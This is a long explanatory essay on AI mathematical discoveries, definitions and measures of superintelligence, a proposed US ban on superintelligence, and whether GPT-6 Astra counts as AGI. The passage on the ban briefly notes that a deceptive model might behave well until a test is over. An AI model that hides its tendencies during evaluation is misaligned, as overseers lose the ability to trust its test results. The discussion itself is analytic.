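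Claude combined a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with work by several mathematicians who had shown how to use a method from 1973 without assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Both were already about the zeta function, so this is a weak example of combining fields, though a good one of combining results. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was no way to extend any of these approaches to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

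Jarred Sumner, who started the work, isn't a mathematician, and Anthropic describes his messages as mostly encouragement. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, suggests that he did slightly more. He offered starting points for three early ideas, which failed, and after Claude proved a bound of one half, he told it to push for two thirds. Claude had already guessed at that target when he asked what to do next.

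In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that has most of the same consequences. Mathematicians had expected a proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that this one uncovered hidden connections between old ones. The article quotes Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, as calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn is a specialist and had studied the proof, so his remark is strong evidence that the model combined ideas in a new way. But it doesn't establish that the ideas came from distant fields, since well-known ideas can come from a single field.

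The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November, is harder to assess. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as a library of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but are still working out what it connects.

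In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador tried to measure automatically how far a proof combines fields. With Claude's help, he divided mathematics into 35 fields and sorted the files of five computer-checked proofs among them, using the names of the files and the results inside. People found three of the proofs, and AI helped to find the other two. The Riemann proof covered the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29%.

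Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician. The share of links is a sensible measure because it counts how often one field depends on another, not just how many fields appear. But a Lean proof must state background that a written proof leaves out, so different choices about what to include could change the figures. A link can also be routine rather than a discovery, since nearly every branch of mathematics uses algebra.

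### What 2026 says about Patel's question

Patel's description of the models was out of date by May 2026, because the unit distance result is a new connection that led to a discovery. His question still applies to earlier models. They had been trained on much of the same mathematics, including the work from the 1960s, but hadn't made the connection, so breadth of knowledge wasn't enough.

According to Bloom, to find the construction, a good mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, expect larger number systems to help, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample and thought of using larger and larger systems, but he found the idea intimidating and knew that it often fails. Bloom credits the model with both enormous patience and familiarity with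 a vast range of techniques.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample themselves in a similar amount of time, but nobody had a reason to bring them together. This gives some support to Cowen's quip, since a connection may go unmade for decades if nobody sets the right people, or the right model, to work on it. But a failure to ask can't be the whole explanation. People had been putting Erdős's problems to models for months, and Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 one of Google DeepMind's agents solved only nine of the 353 it tried. The likeliest explanation is that models already had the knowledge but could not pursue an unpromising idea through a long argument without losing track of the argument.

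Wood adds that the successes are misleading without the failures, including all the incorrect proofs AI has produced. In the same month, Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that AI systems were still mostly rehashing techniques from the existing literature. That is compatible with connecting fields, since Swanson's discovery also came entirely from published facts. Patel's own example was a cure, however, and mathematics is weak evidence about medicine because a computer can check a proof overnight, while doctors have to test a cure on patients.

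### Models with tools and teams of agents

When a system consists of several parts, a tester has to decide what counts as one mind. Suppose a model uses a search engine to investigate the forged letter. If it finds the history of the dye in one source and the blockade in another, and concludes from them that the letter is forged, it has combined the fields even though it knew neither fact beforehand. If it finds an article that says the letter is forged, it has only looked up the answer. The score is the same either way, so the tester has to read the search record to tell which happened.

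Han and colleagues examined such records. All 11 models they tested did better with tools, though the best score rose only from 54.9% to 56.1%. Using tools corrected 708 wrong answers but made 250 right answers wrong. Among the corrections that the researchers could classify, the most common reason, at 48.2%, was that the model had looked up a fact. Of the answers that became wrong, 47.8% did so because the model failed to combine the new information with the original evidence.

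In Claude's work on the zeta function, one copy of Claude acted as coordinator and launched about sixty others, each with a written brief. These copies could see only the brief and the files named in it, not the conversation or the other agents. Their position was much like that of the experts in separate rooms, but the coordinator, unlike the clerk, read what they sent back.

According to Anthropic's account, one agent, R4, tried to construct a mathematical space with certain properties and failed because some quantities that should have been positive came out negative. The coordinator did nothing with this for twelve hours, until Sumner asked for more ideas. It then brought in a theory from another part of mathematics, about operators on spaces that allow negative values, suggested that R4's obstacle might be useful, and briefed a new agent, E2, to try. E2 found that the plan didn't work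 as written, reversed it and proved the bound of one half. Another agent then found the inequality that raised the bound to two thirds.

The team of agents did more than pass results along, but each time pieces were combined, a single copy of Claude with all the necessary pieces in front of it did the combining. The agents also differed less than a chemist and a historian do, because they were copies of one model with the same training and differed only in what they had read and worked out that day. Claude wrote the account itself, and nobody has independently verified the mathematics in it, although *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that a later proof by a different method reached the same bounds.

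A team can also succeed without combining its members' knowledge. If each of sixty agents has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. To show that a team combines its members' knowledge, a tester would have to compare it with the same number of agents working alone, and with one agent given the same total computing time.

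### Cognitive synergy and the global workspace

Some researchers think that integration requires a particular design inside a single system. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", calls his version cognitive synergy. In his view, a mind has several kinds of memory, such as those for facts, skills and events, each with its own learning process. Each process will get stuck on some problems, and the mind is generally intelligent only if the other processes can help the stuck one while it is still working, so they need access to its unfinished work and not just its final answer.

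The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a different arrangement in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. In his global workspace theory, many specialised processes work at the same time and compete to put a message into a workspace that can hold very little. The workspace broadcasts the winning message to all of them. Some AI researchers have built neural networks this way, with separate modules that communicate through a small shared memory.

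In the case of the forged letter, both experts had answered their own questions correctly, so a system in which experts helped each other only when they were stuck would have missed the forgery. With a broadcast, the historian would have heard about the dye and remembered the blockade, even though the chemist had no reason to think a historian would care. But deciding what to broadcast is difficult, because the dye might be one of a hundred things the chemist noticed.

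Claude's team had neither design. All reports went to the coordinator, which decided what each new agent would read, and that may be part of why R4's result went unused for twelve hours. The team still succeeded, and the model that solved the unit distance problem had no reported division into specialists. Neither design can therefore be necessary, at least in the form of separate, identifiable parts.

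Engineers can test whether a system combines information from its parts by blocking communication between them. If the system then scores the same on separate steps but lower on combined tasks, it was using that communication to combine the information.

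## How intelligence above the human range is defined and measured

Superintelligence is easier to define than to measure. Most tests of intelligence compare the test-taker with people, and people write the questions and mark the answers. Once a machine is better than everyone, there is nobody left to compare it with, and sometimes people cannot mark its work.

### Definitions

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the classic definition of machine intelligence above the human range in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. But a machine that surpassed every engineer at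 designing AI could start this process even if it lacked other human abilities and so didn't meet Good's definition.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and he described three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. One that ran 10,000 times as fast would do a year's thinking in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

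A badly designed test can miss or misidentify these forms of superintelligence. A pure speed superintelligence would score about the same as a person on a test with no time limit, but might look like a quality superintelligence if the limit were tight. Current models already have a lot of speed without the other forms of superintelligence. On GDPval's office tasks, GPT-5 was far faster than the experts, but its work was usually no better.

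In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument as three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI above the human level. The third is that if there is AI above the human level, there will be AI at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The third premise relies on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

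If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows about 117-fold over 50 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers recognised that such diminishing returns could stop an intelligence explosion.

Both calculations treat intelligence as an amount on a single scale with a true zero, because otherwise "10% more intelligent" has no meaning. IQ is not such a scale. Chalmers knew that many people doubt one exists, so he restated the argument without assuming one. The new version assumes only that some ability, such as skill at designing AI, lets a system build another system with more of that ability, and that the other abilities people care about tend to rise with it. AI models' scores do rise together on current benchmarks,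 but nobody knows whether they would if one ability went far beyond the human range.

Morris and colleagues define superintelligence by how a system ranks against people. A general system qualifies if it reaches their "Superhuman" level, where it outperforms every human. They drop the word "greatly" from Bostrom's definition, so a system that narrowly beat the best person at everything would qualify. They also expect a superintelligence to do things no person can, such as communicate with animals. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* uses growth instead of rank, and its closest equivalent to superintelligence is a system that keeps improving itself, without human help, across many different sets of tests.

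### Why IQ can't be extended

An IQ of 200 is 100 points, or 6.67 standard deviations, above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion has an IQ that high. If all of the roughly eight billion people alive were tested, probably nobody would reach 200, and the top scorer would have an IQ of about 195. Testers use much smaller samples. In a sample of 2,200 people, the top scorer's rank corresponds to an IQ of about 150, and any higher score is an extrapolation.

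If a machine beats everyone in the sample, its rank shows only that it came first. Raw scores don't reliably measure its lead, because a tester could produce almost any IQ by choosing how many impossible questions to add. Suppose a test has 60 questions, and people average 40 with a standard deviation of 8. A machine with full marks gets an IQ of 137.5. To leave more room at the top, the tester adds 40 questions that no person can answer. People's scores stay the same, but if the same machine answers everything, its IQ is now 212.5. With 100 extra questions instead of 40, it would be 325.

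### Ratings from contests

In a contest, a better machine can always beat the previous winner, so there is no need for a human at the top of the scale. Chess players use a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

A's expected share of the points = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to take 91% of the game points between them. Suppose a player is rated 2000 and machine A takes 91% of the game points against her, so A is rated 2400. If machine B does equally well against A, and machine C does equally well against B, then C is rated 3200. The formula predicts that C would take 99.9% of the game points against the original player. Confirming that directly would take thousands of games, but each step in the chain takes far fewer.

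Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, and the best programs have ratings above 3600 on their own lists. The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because programs earn theirs almost entirely by playing each other.

The chain also assumes that if B beats A and A beats a person, B will beat the person too. This assumption can be badly wrong. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, had won 14 of 15 games against a program thought to be far stronger than any human. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for weaknesses. A rating averages results against ordinary opponents, so it can fail to reflect a flaw that hardly any of them exploit.

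Chess ratings need no human judge, because the rules determine who has won. Public chatbot leaderboards use similar mathematics, but people vote for the better of two answers. If the voters can't tell which of two proofs is correct, the rating measures which one looks more convincing. People judging a debate between two superhuman lawyers would have the same problem.

### Systems and questions on one scale

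Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. In its simplest version,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. A test-taker two units above the question has an 88% chance, and one two units below it has a 12% chance.

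Suppose people and two machines take three sets of questions, with these results.

| Questions | People | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Hard | 12% | 88% | not tested |
| Very hard | 0% | 12% | 50% |

Set people's ability at 0. They get 88% of the easy questions right, which puts those at −2, and 12% of the hard ones, which puts those at 2. Machine A gets 88% on the hard set, so its ability is two units higher, at 4. It gets only 12% on the very hard set, so that set's difficulty is 6. Machine B gets half of the very hard set right, so its ability is also 6. The method has placed B six units above people, although no person answered any of the questions B took. (The model predicts that people would get about one in 400 of them right, so a score of 0% is no surprise.)

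Epoch AI uses this approach for its Capabilities Index, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It uses many models' scores to estimate each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks they did take. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is not based on human scores, though its numbers look like IQs.

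If machine B had scored 100%, the model would put no upper limit on its ability, and testers would need harder questions. They would also need a way to check the answers, which is easy even for some questions that nobody can solve. A tester can multiply two huge prime numbers and ask the machine to recover them from the product, have a computer check a proof, or wait to see whether a forecast comes true. Nobody has an equally good way to check a plan for reforming a country's courts. Item response scores above the human range will therefore come mostly from mathematics, programming and other fields where answers are easy to check, and they may be a poor guide to ability in other fields.

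*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to do better on the kinds of simple everyday question that people found harder. This goes against another assumption, that questions harder for people are also harder for machines. Across 19 kinds of question, the rank correlation between people's accuracy and that of 18 models was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models' lowest scores included those for counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy.

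That result may exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and the models' scores come from a smaller set than the people's. But a single scale can't fit two groups that find opposite things difficult. Models may still share a scale with each other, but "six units above people" is meaningless unless that scale also fits people.

### Task demands and task length

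Another approach is to work out what a task requires before anyone attempts it. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They described increasing levels of demand on 18 scales, such as how much knowledge or reasoning a task needs, and had a language model grade thousands of questions using these descriptions. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it solves 90% of tasks at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 10% at level 5, its ability is 4.

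This method doesn't need a human comparison group, but people still have to write the descriptions, and it is hard to describe levels of reasoning that nobody has reached. The top grade is "5 and above", so a brilliant human and a machine far beyond any human would get the same grade. Nobody can be sure what an unsolved problem demands, either. Before an AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane, few people would have guessed that a fairly short list of hints might be enough.

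METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from seconds to many hours. It then had AI models try the same tasks and fitted a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

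Hours are easy to understand and have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one horizon is twice another. But the figure depends heavily on the required success rate. Suppose a model has a horizon of ten hours, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. Its odds are then 4 to 1, or 80%, on tasks that take a person two and a half hours. For a 99% success rate, the tasks can take a person only about six minutes.

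When no person can do a task, METR has no human time to measure it by. Erdős's conjecture went unresolved for 80 years, but it would be a mistake to call it an 80-year task, because nobody spent 80 years working on it. METR could ask experts to estimate how long they would have needed, but they would be guessing about work they had failed to do.

### "Virtually all domains" in late 2026

By the end of 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues at Google designed an exam to test how reliably such systems do easy things. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

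Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four picked at random from the six for each of the four questions in a group, are all right. A model that gets three of the questions right every time and the fourth right five times out of six scores 33% for that group, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four answers to the fourth question leave out the wrong one.

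| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, which requires being right 16 times in a row. Human volunteers were not tested this way, but they might score lower. On a single try, individual volunteers correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they saw, compared with 96% to 98% for the top five models. The volunteers' figure is also inflated because Kelly and colleagues had removed any question that fewer than three of four people solved.

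Astra's errors seem to come from a few specific weaknesses rather than general unreliability. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97.8% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only 70% of the time. Astra did so 92.4% of the time because it repeatedly got the same few questions wrong. Across all the models, about three quarters of wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, and more reasoning didn't help much with those. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

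People already get most of the exam's questions right, so it can show where a system falls short but not that it "greatly exceeds" people at anything. Harder tasks provide better evidence that current systems don't meet Bostrom's definition. In November, none of six leading models met Epoch AI's staff standard on any of its regular tasks, so they are hardly far above people at planning research or designing graphics. They are far above almost everyone at some kinds of mathematics, but such uneven performance clearly doesn't meet the definition's requirement of "virtually all domains".

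### Superhuman fields and superhuman integration

Superhuman ability in each field does not guarantee superhuman integration, or even ordinary integration. If the chemist and the historian in their separate rooms became superhuman at their own subjects, they would still fail to expose the forged letter, because neither hears what the other knows.

Whether this panel counts as superintelligent depends on what counts as a domain. The panel is superhuman in all 50 fields, but those fields form 1,225 pairs, and if each pair is also a domain, the panel fails in 1,225 of 1,275 domains. Bostrom's definition gives no rule for counting domains. Good's definition is clearer here because it requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and exposing a forgery is one.

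Integration is easier to test in a system that performs very well in each field. If a system gets 99% of the chemistry steps and 99% of the history steps right, it should get between 98% and 99% of the combined tasks right, however its errors overlap. A score of 90% would be clear evidence of trouble combining the fields. For a weak system, the expected range is so wide that almost any result would fit.

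Before calling a system's integration of fields superhuman, a tester would also need to compare it with teams of specialists, since two specialists who talk to each other can combine their fields. The test would need problems that such teams fail to solve even though they can do every step separately. Nobody has yet run this comparison. The AI that disproved Erdős's conjecture made a connection that mathematicians had missed, but a single success doesn't show how often a system finds such connections.

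### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Definitions of superintelligence could soon matter in court. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban superintelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

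According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people in most fields or tasks, or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power. The performance test is easier to meet than Bostrom's because it uses "most" instead of "virtually all" and omits "greatly". A summary that Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition. It included systems that "match" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so, which would have banned many versions of AGI as well.

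Neither wording makes clear whether the standard is the average adult or a specialist in each task. A court would also have to decide what counts as one domain, which could determine whether someone goes to prison.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

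Banning precursors makes sense because nobody can test whether a system is superintelligent until it exists, and by then a ban may be too late. But the traits that define a precursor are also hard to test for. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason asks whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, and the term has no numerical threshold.

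Deception is even harder to test for. Any model that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive, so nearly every chatbot would test positive for that capacity. A test of whether a model tends to deceive depends on the situations the tester thinks of, and a model that is very good at deception might behave well until the test is over. A negative result for any of these traits is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a better harness can reveal an ability that didn't show up with the first, as happened with the ARC games.

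Reason also points out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate research, which would make those models illegal. That is a fair reading, but it may not trouble the sponsors, who want to pause advanced AI development anyway. The bill uses a simpler test for the pause, which covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to Stan. An inspector can check that figure in a company's records, but it measures the computation used to train a system rather than what the system can do. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can outperform an older one above it.

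## Was GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent? One system under the rival definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left others to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, had supplied the chips used to train Astra, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

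Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, pointed out the following week. Journalists supplied different definitions for them. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the one in OpenAI's charter, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that Brockman had used OpenAI's other definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". A system could easily meet one definition and not the other.

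Brockman gave some hints about what he meant. Fortune (2026) reported that he tied the start of the AGI era to computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the real question was whether a system could learn from its user and adapt, even if only by writing notes to itself. But he also called AGI "this almost blurry thing" and thought the model that crossed "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. That is a prediction about what people will agree to call AGI, and it doesn't depend on any particular capability of Astra's.

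In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, and said it had already arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts Huang's September post as his third such declaration and notes that it didn't mention the billion dollars. Nobody has shown that Astra could build such a company.

### The sceptics and the ten tasks

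Astra earned its most striking scores on ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the games measure only fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, thought the model looked like a genuine advance but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. He suggested trying it on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had bet on in December 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

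Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort the tasks by how many people could do them.

| Who could do it | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert |
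| The most proficient people | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. The eight successes can't come from completely separate systems, though developers may spend around $1 million on computing and ten weeks of one person's time adapting a system to a task. A panel of judges decides.

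The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system needs at least two from the last group to reach eight. Hardly anyone alive could do that. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, and the list is indeed far too strict as a definition of human-level intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system with fewer lacks it.

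Some of the tasks look closer to being achieved than they did in 2024. OpenAI used Astra to turn a new proof about the equations of fluid flow into computer-checkable form, although the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Astra's play on the ARC games resembles the video-game task, but the ARC games, unlike many video games, wait for the player to move. The film task is probably the most informative one left, because almost any adult can do it and it has no answer key to practise on.

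Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is a weak objection to a claim of human-level intelligence, which doesn't require outdoing people, so his main complaint is about creativity. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to today's models in general because he thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet. In Chollet's terms, Bach is counting all the experience a model had before the test, so learning any number of games efficiently during the test wouldn't answer his objection.

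### The view that it came earlier

Other researchers think AGI arrived before Brockman and Huang said it had. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day had achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people would later recognise them as its first true examples. Agüera y Arcas has since explained to Musser why he thinks such narrow training produced broad abilities. To predict the next word of any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, so he suspects that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do almost anything else. He accepts that people are different, since some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still play chess.

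In February 2026 *Nature* published a similar argument by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) began *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* with the Turing test, which they think a language model has now passed. According to *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophical reply, they also argue that AI can do many of the clever things people do and that the best systems aren't confined to one kind of problem. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems with general intelligence now exist.

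*Turing cycles* objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because many people now take "AGI" to mean superintelligence, so a reader could accept that a chatbot has some general intelligence and still deny that it is an AGI.

In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that Chen and colleagues mistake good performance on tests for flexibility in the world. They recall an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before. Nobody concluded that the pigeons reasoned as people do. They also describe a comparison in which language models and people often reached the same verdict on how reliable news sources were, but when the evidence was thin, the people held back and the models stayed confident.

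The news example is the better one. Confidence without evidence is a fault in the models' behaviour, and a good test can catch it. The pigeons show that two minds can produce the same behaviour in different ways, but that counts against a machine only if the difference makes it fail somewhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also played down AI's solutions to some of Erdős's problems as a recombination of existing techniques. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November makes it much harder to dismiss AI mathematics as limited to obscure problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold current systems to Legg and Hutter's definition, which has no pass mark, so there is no way to tell whether any system has met it.

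### The AGI Society's comparison

On September 10 the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Its list includes the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test, and some tests that need a robot, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Astra had been scored on many tests, but few were designed to detect general intelligence. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. ARC Prize evaluated Astra independently. The Lovelace test requires a machine to originate something that its designers can't explain by its design. For this test and the Turing test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Society adds that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

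Crediting Astra with an earlier GPT's Turing test result is fairly harmless, since a newer model can probably hold a conversation at least as well. Doing the same with other results is riskier. One commonly cited sign of OpenAI's progress that week was its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Astra formalised the proof, but a stronger internal model found it, so the solution is good evidence of what OpenAI can build and much weaker evidence of what the product available to customers could do.

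Sceptics make the same mistake. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI, and described spending three hours supervising GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

The harness raises a similar problem, since Astra's ARC scores depended heavily on it. When Astra could write and run programs, for example, it had tools that ARC Prize's human players lacked. Claims about Astra should be based on how it performs with the tools its users get. OpenAI's unreleased models could fairly be included in a claim that the company has reached AGI, as long as one of them has the whole range of abilities.

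### The verdicts

The table applies each definition to Astra as released in September.

| Definition | What it requires | Evidence for Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mental tests share | Scores that rise and fall together across many AI systems | One system has no correlations | Untested, and can't be tested on Astra alone |
| Success across many environments | High expected reward over all computable environments | Scores on a few dozen games | Untested |
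| Efficient learning | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC levels, after an unknown amount of training | Untested beyond the games |
| Full human range, by ability | Full marks on all ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No published score; GPT-5 got 57% | Untested |
| Full human range, by task | Matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Excellent mathematics, but weak results on professional projects | Untested |
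| Most paid work | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | As good as a professional on about 21% of selected freelance projects | No |
| Breadth alone | An open-ended range of tasks, at a modest level | Mathematics, software, games, documents | Yes |

The "no" for paid work is the least certain of the firm verdicts, because the freelance projects leave out most programming, where models are strong. But they also leave out all physical work, and Astra would have to beat people at nearly everything else to make up for that. Epoch AI tried Astra on research and design tasks and couldn't use any of its work without changes.

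If breadth alone is enough for general intelligence, Astra clearly qualifies, but so did models in 2023. AGI would then have arrived years before Astra, so this definition can't support Huang's announcement. TechSpot (2026) also notes that Astra trails Claude in some areas, which makes it hard to see why Astra in particular should mark the arrival of AGI.

Forrester, a consultancy, says that AGI arrived with Astra. It had written down its criteria of learning, collaboration and building tools a year in advance. It found that Astra clearly builds tools, learns only within a session, and collaborates unreliably. Forrester classed this as "competent AGI", the first of its four stages. But this stage only requires a system to work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", and a system that met only that standard would hardly count as generally intelligent.

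### Who gets to decide

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for checking whether the public could use an existing definition of AGI to settle a claim that a system meets it.

The first step is to identify what the definition counts as an achievement, which might be tasks done, workers replaced, a profile of abilities or skills learned efficiently. The next steps are to spell out what the wording leaves unstated, score the definition on five criteria and audit the people behind it. The audit covers who wrote the definition, who profits if a system is judged generally intelligent, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it and who may change the rules later.

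His own example was the claim that AI outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that the claim gets its force from "well-educated adult", which sets a high standard, while "many tasks" requires very little. Nobody else has tried the procedure yet, so its verdicts are less trustworthy than the questions it raises.

Huang's claim can't be assessed because he gave no definition. If Brockman meant "generally smarter than humans", he still left open which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions and with what tools. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney listed these questions for Information Age.

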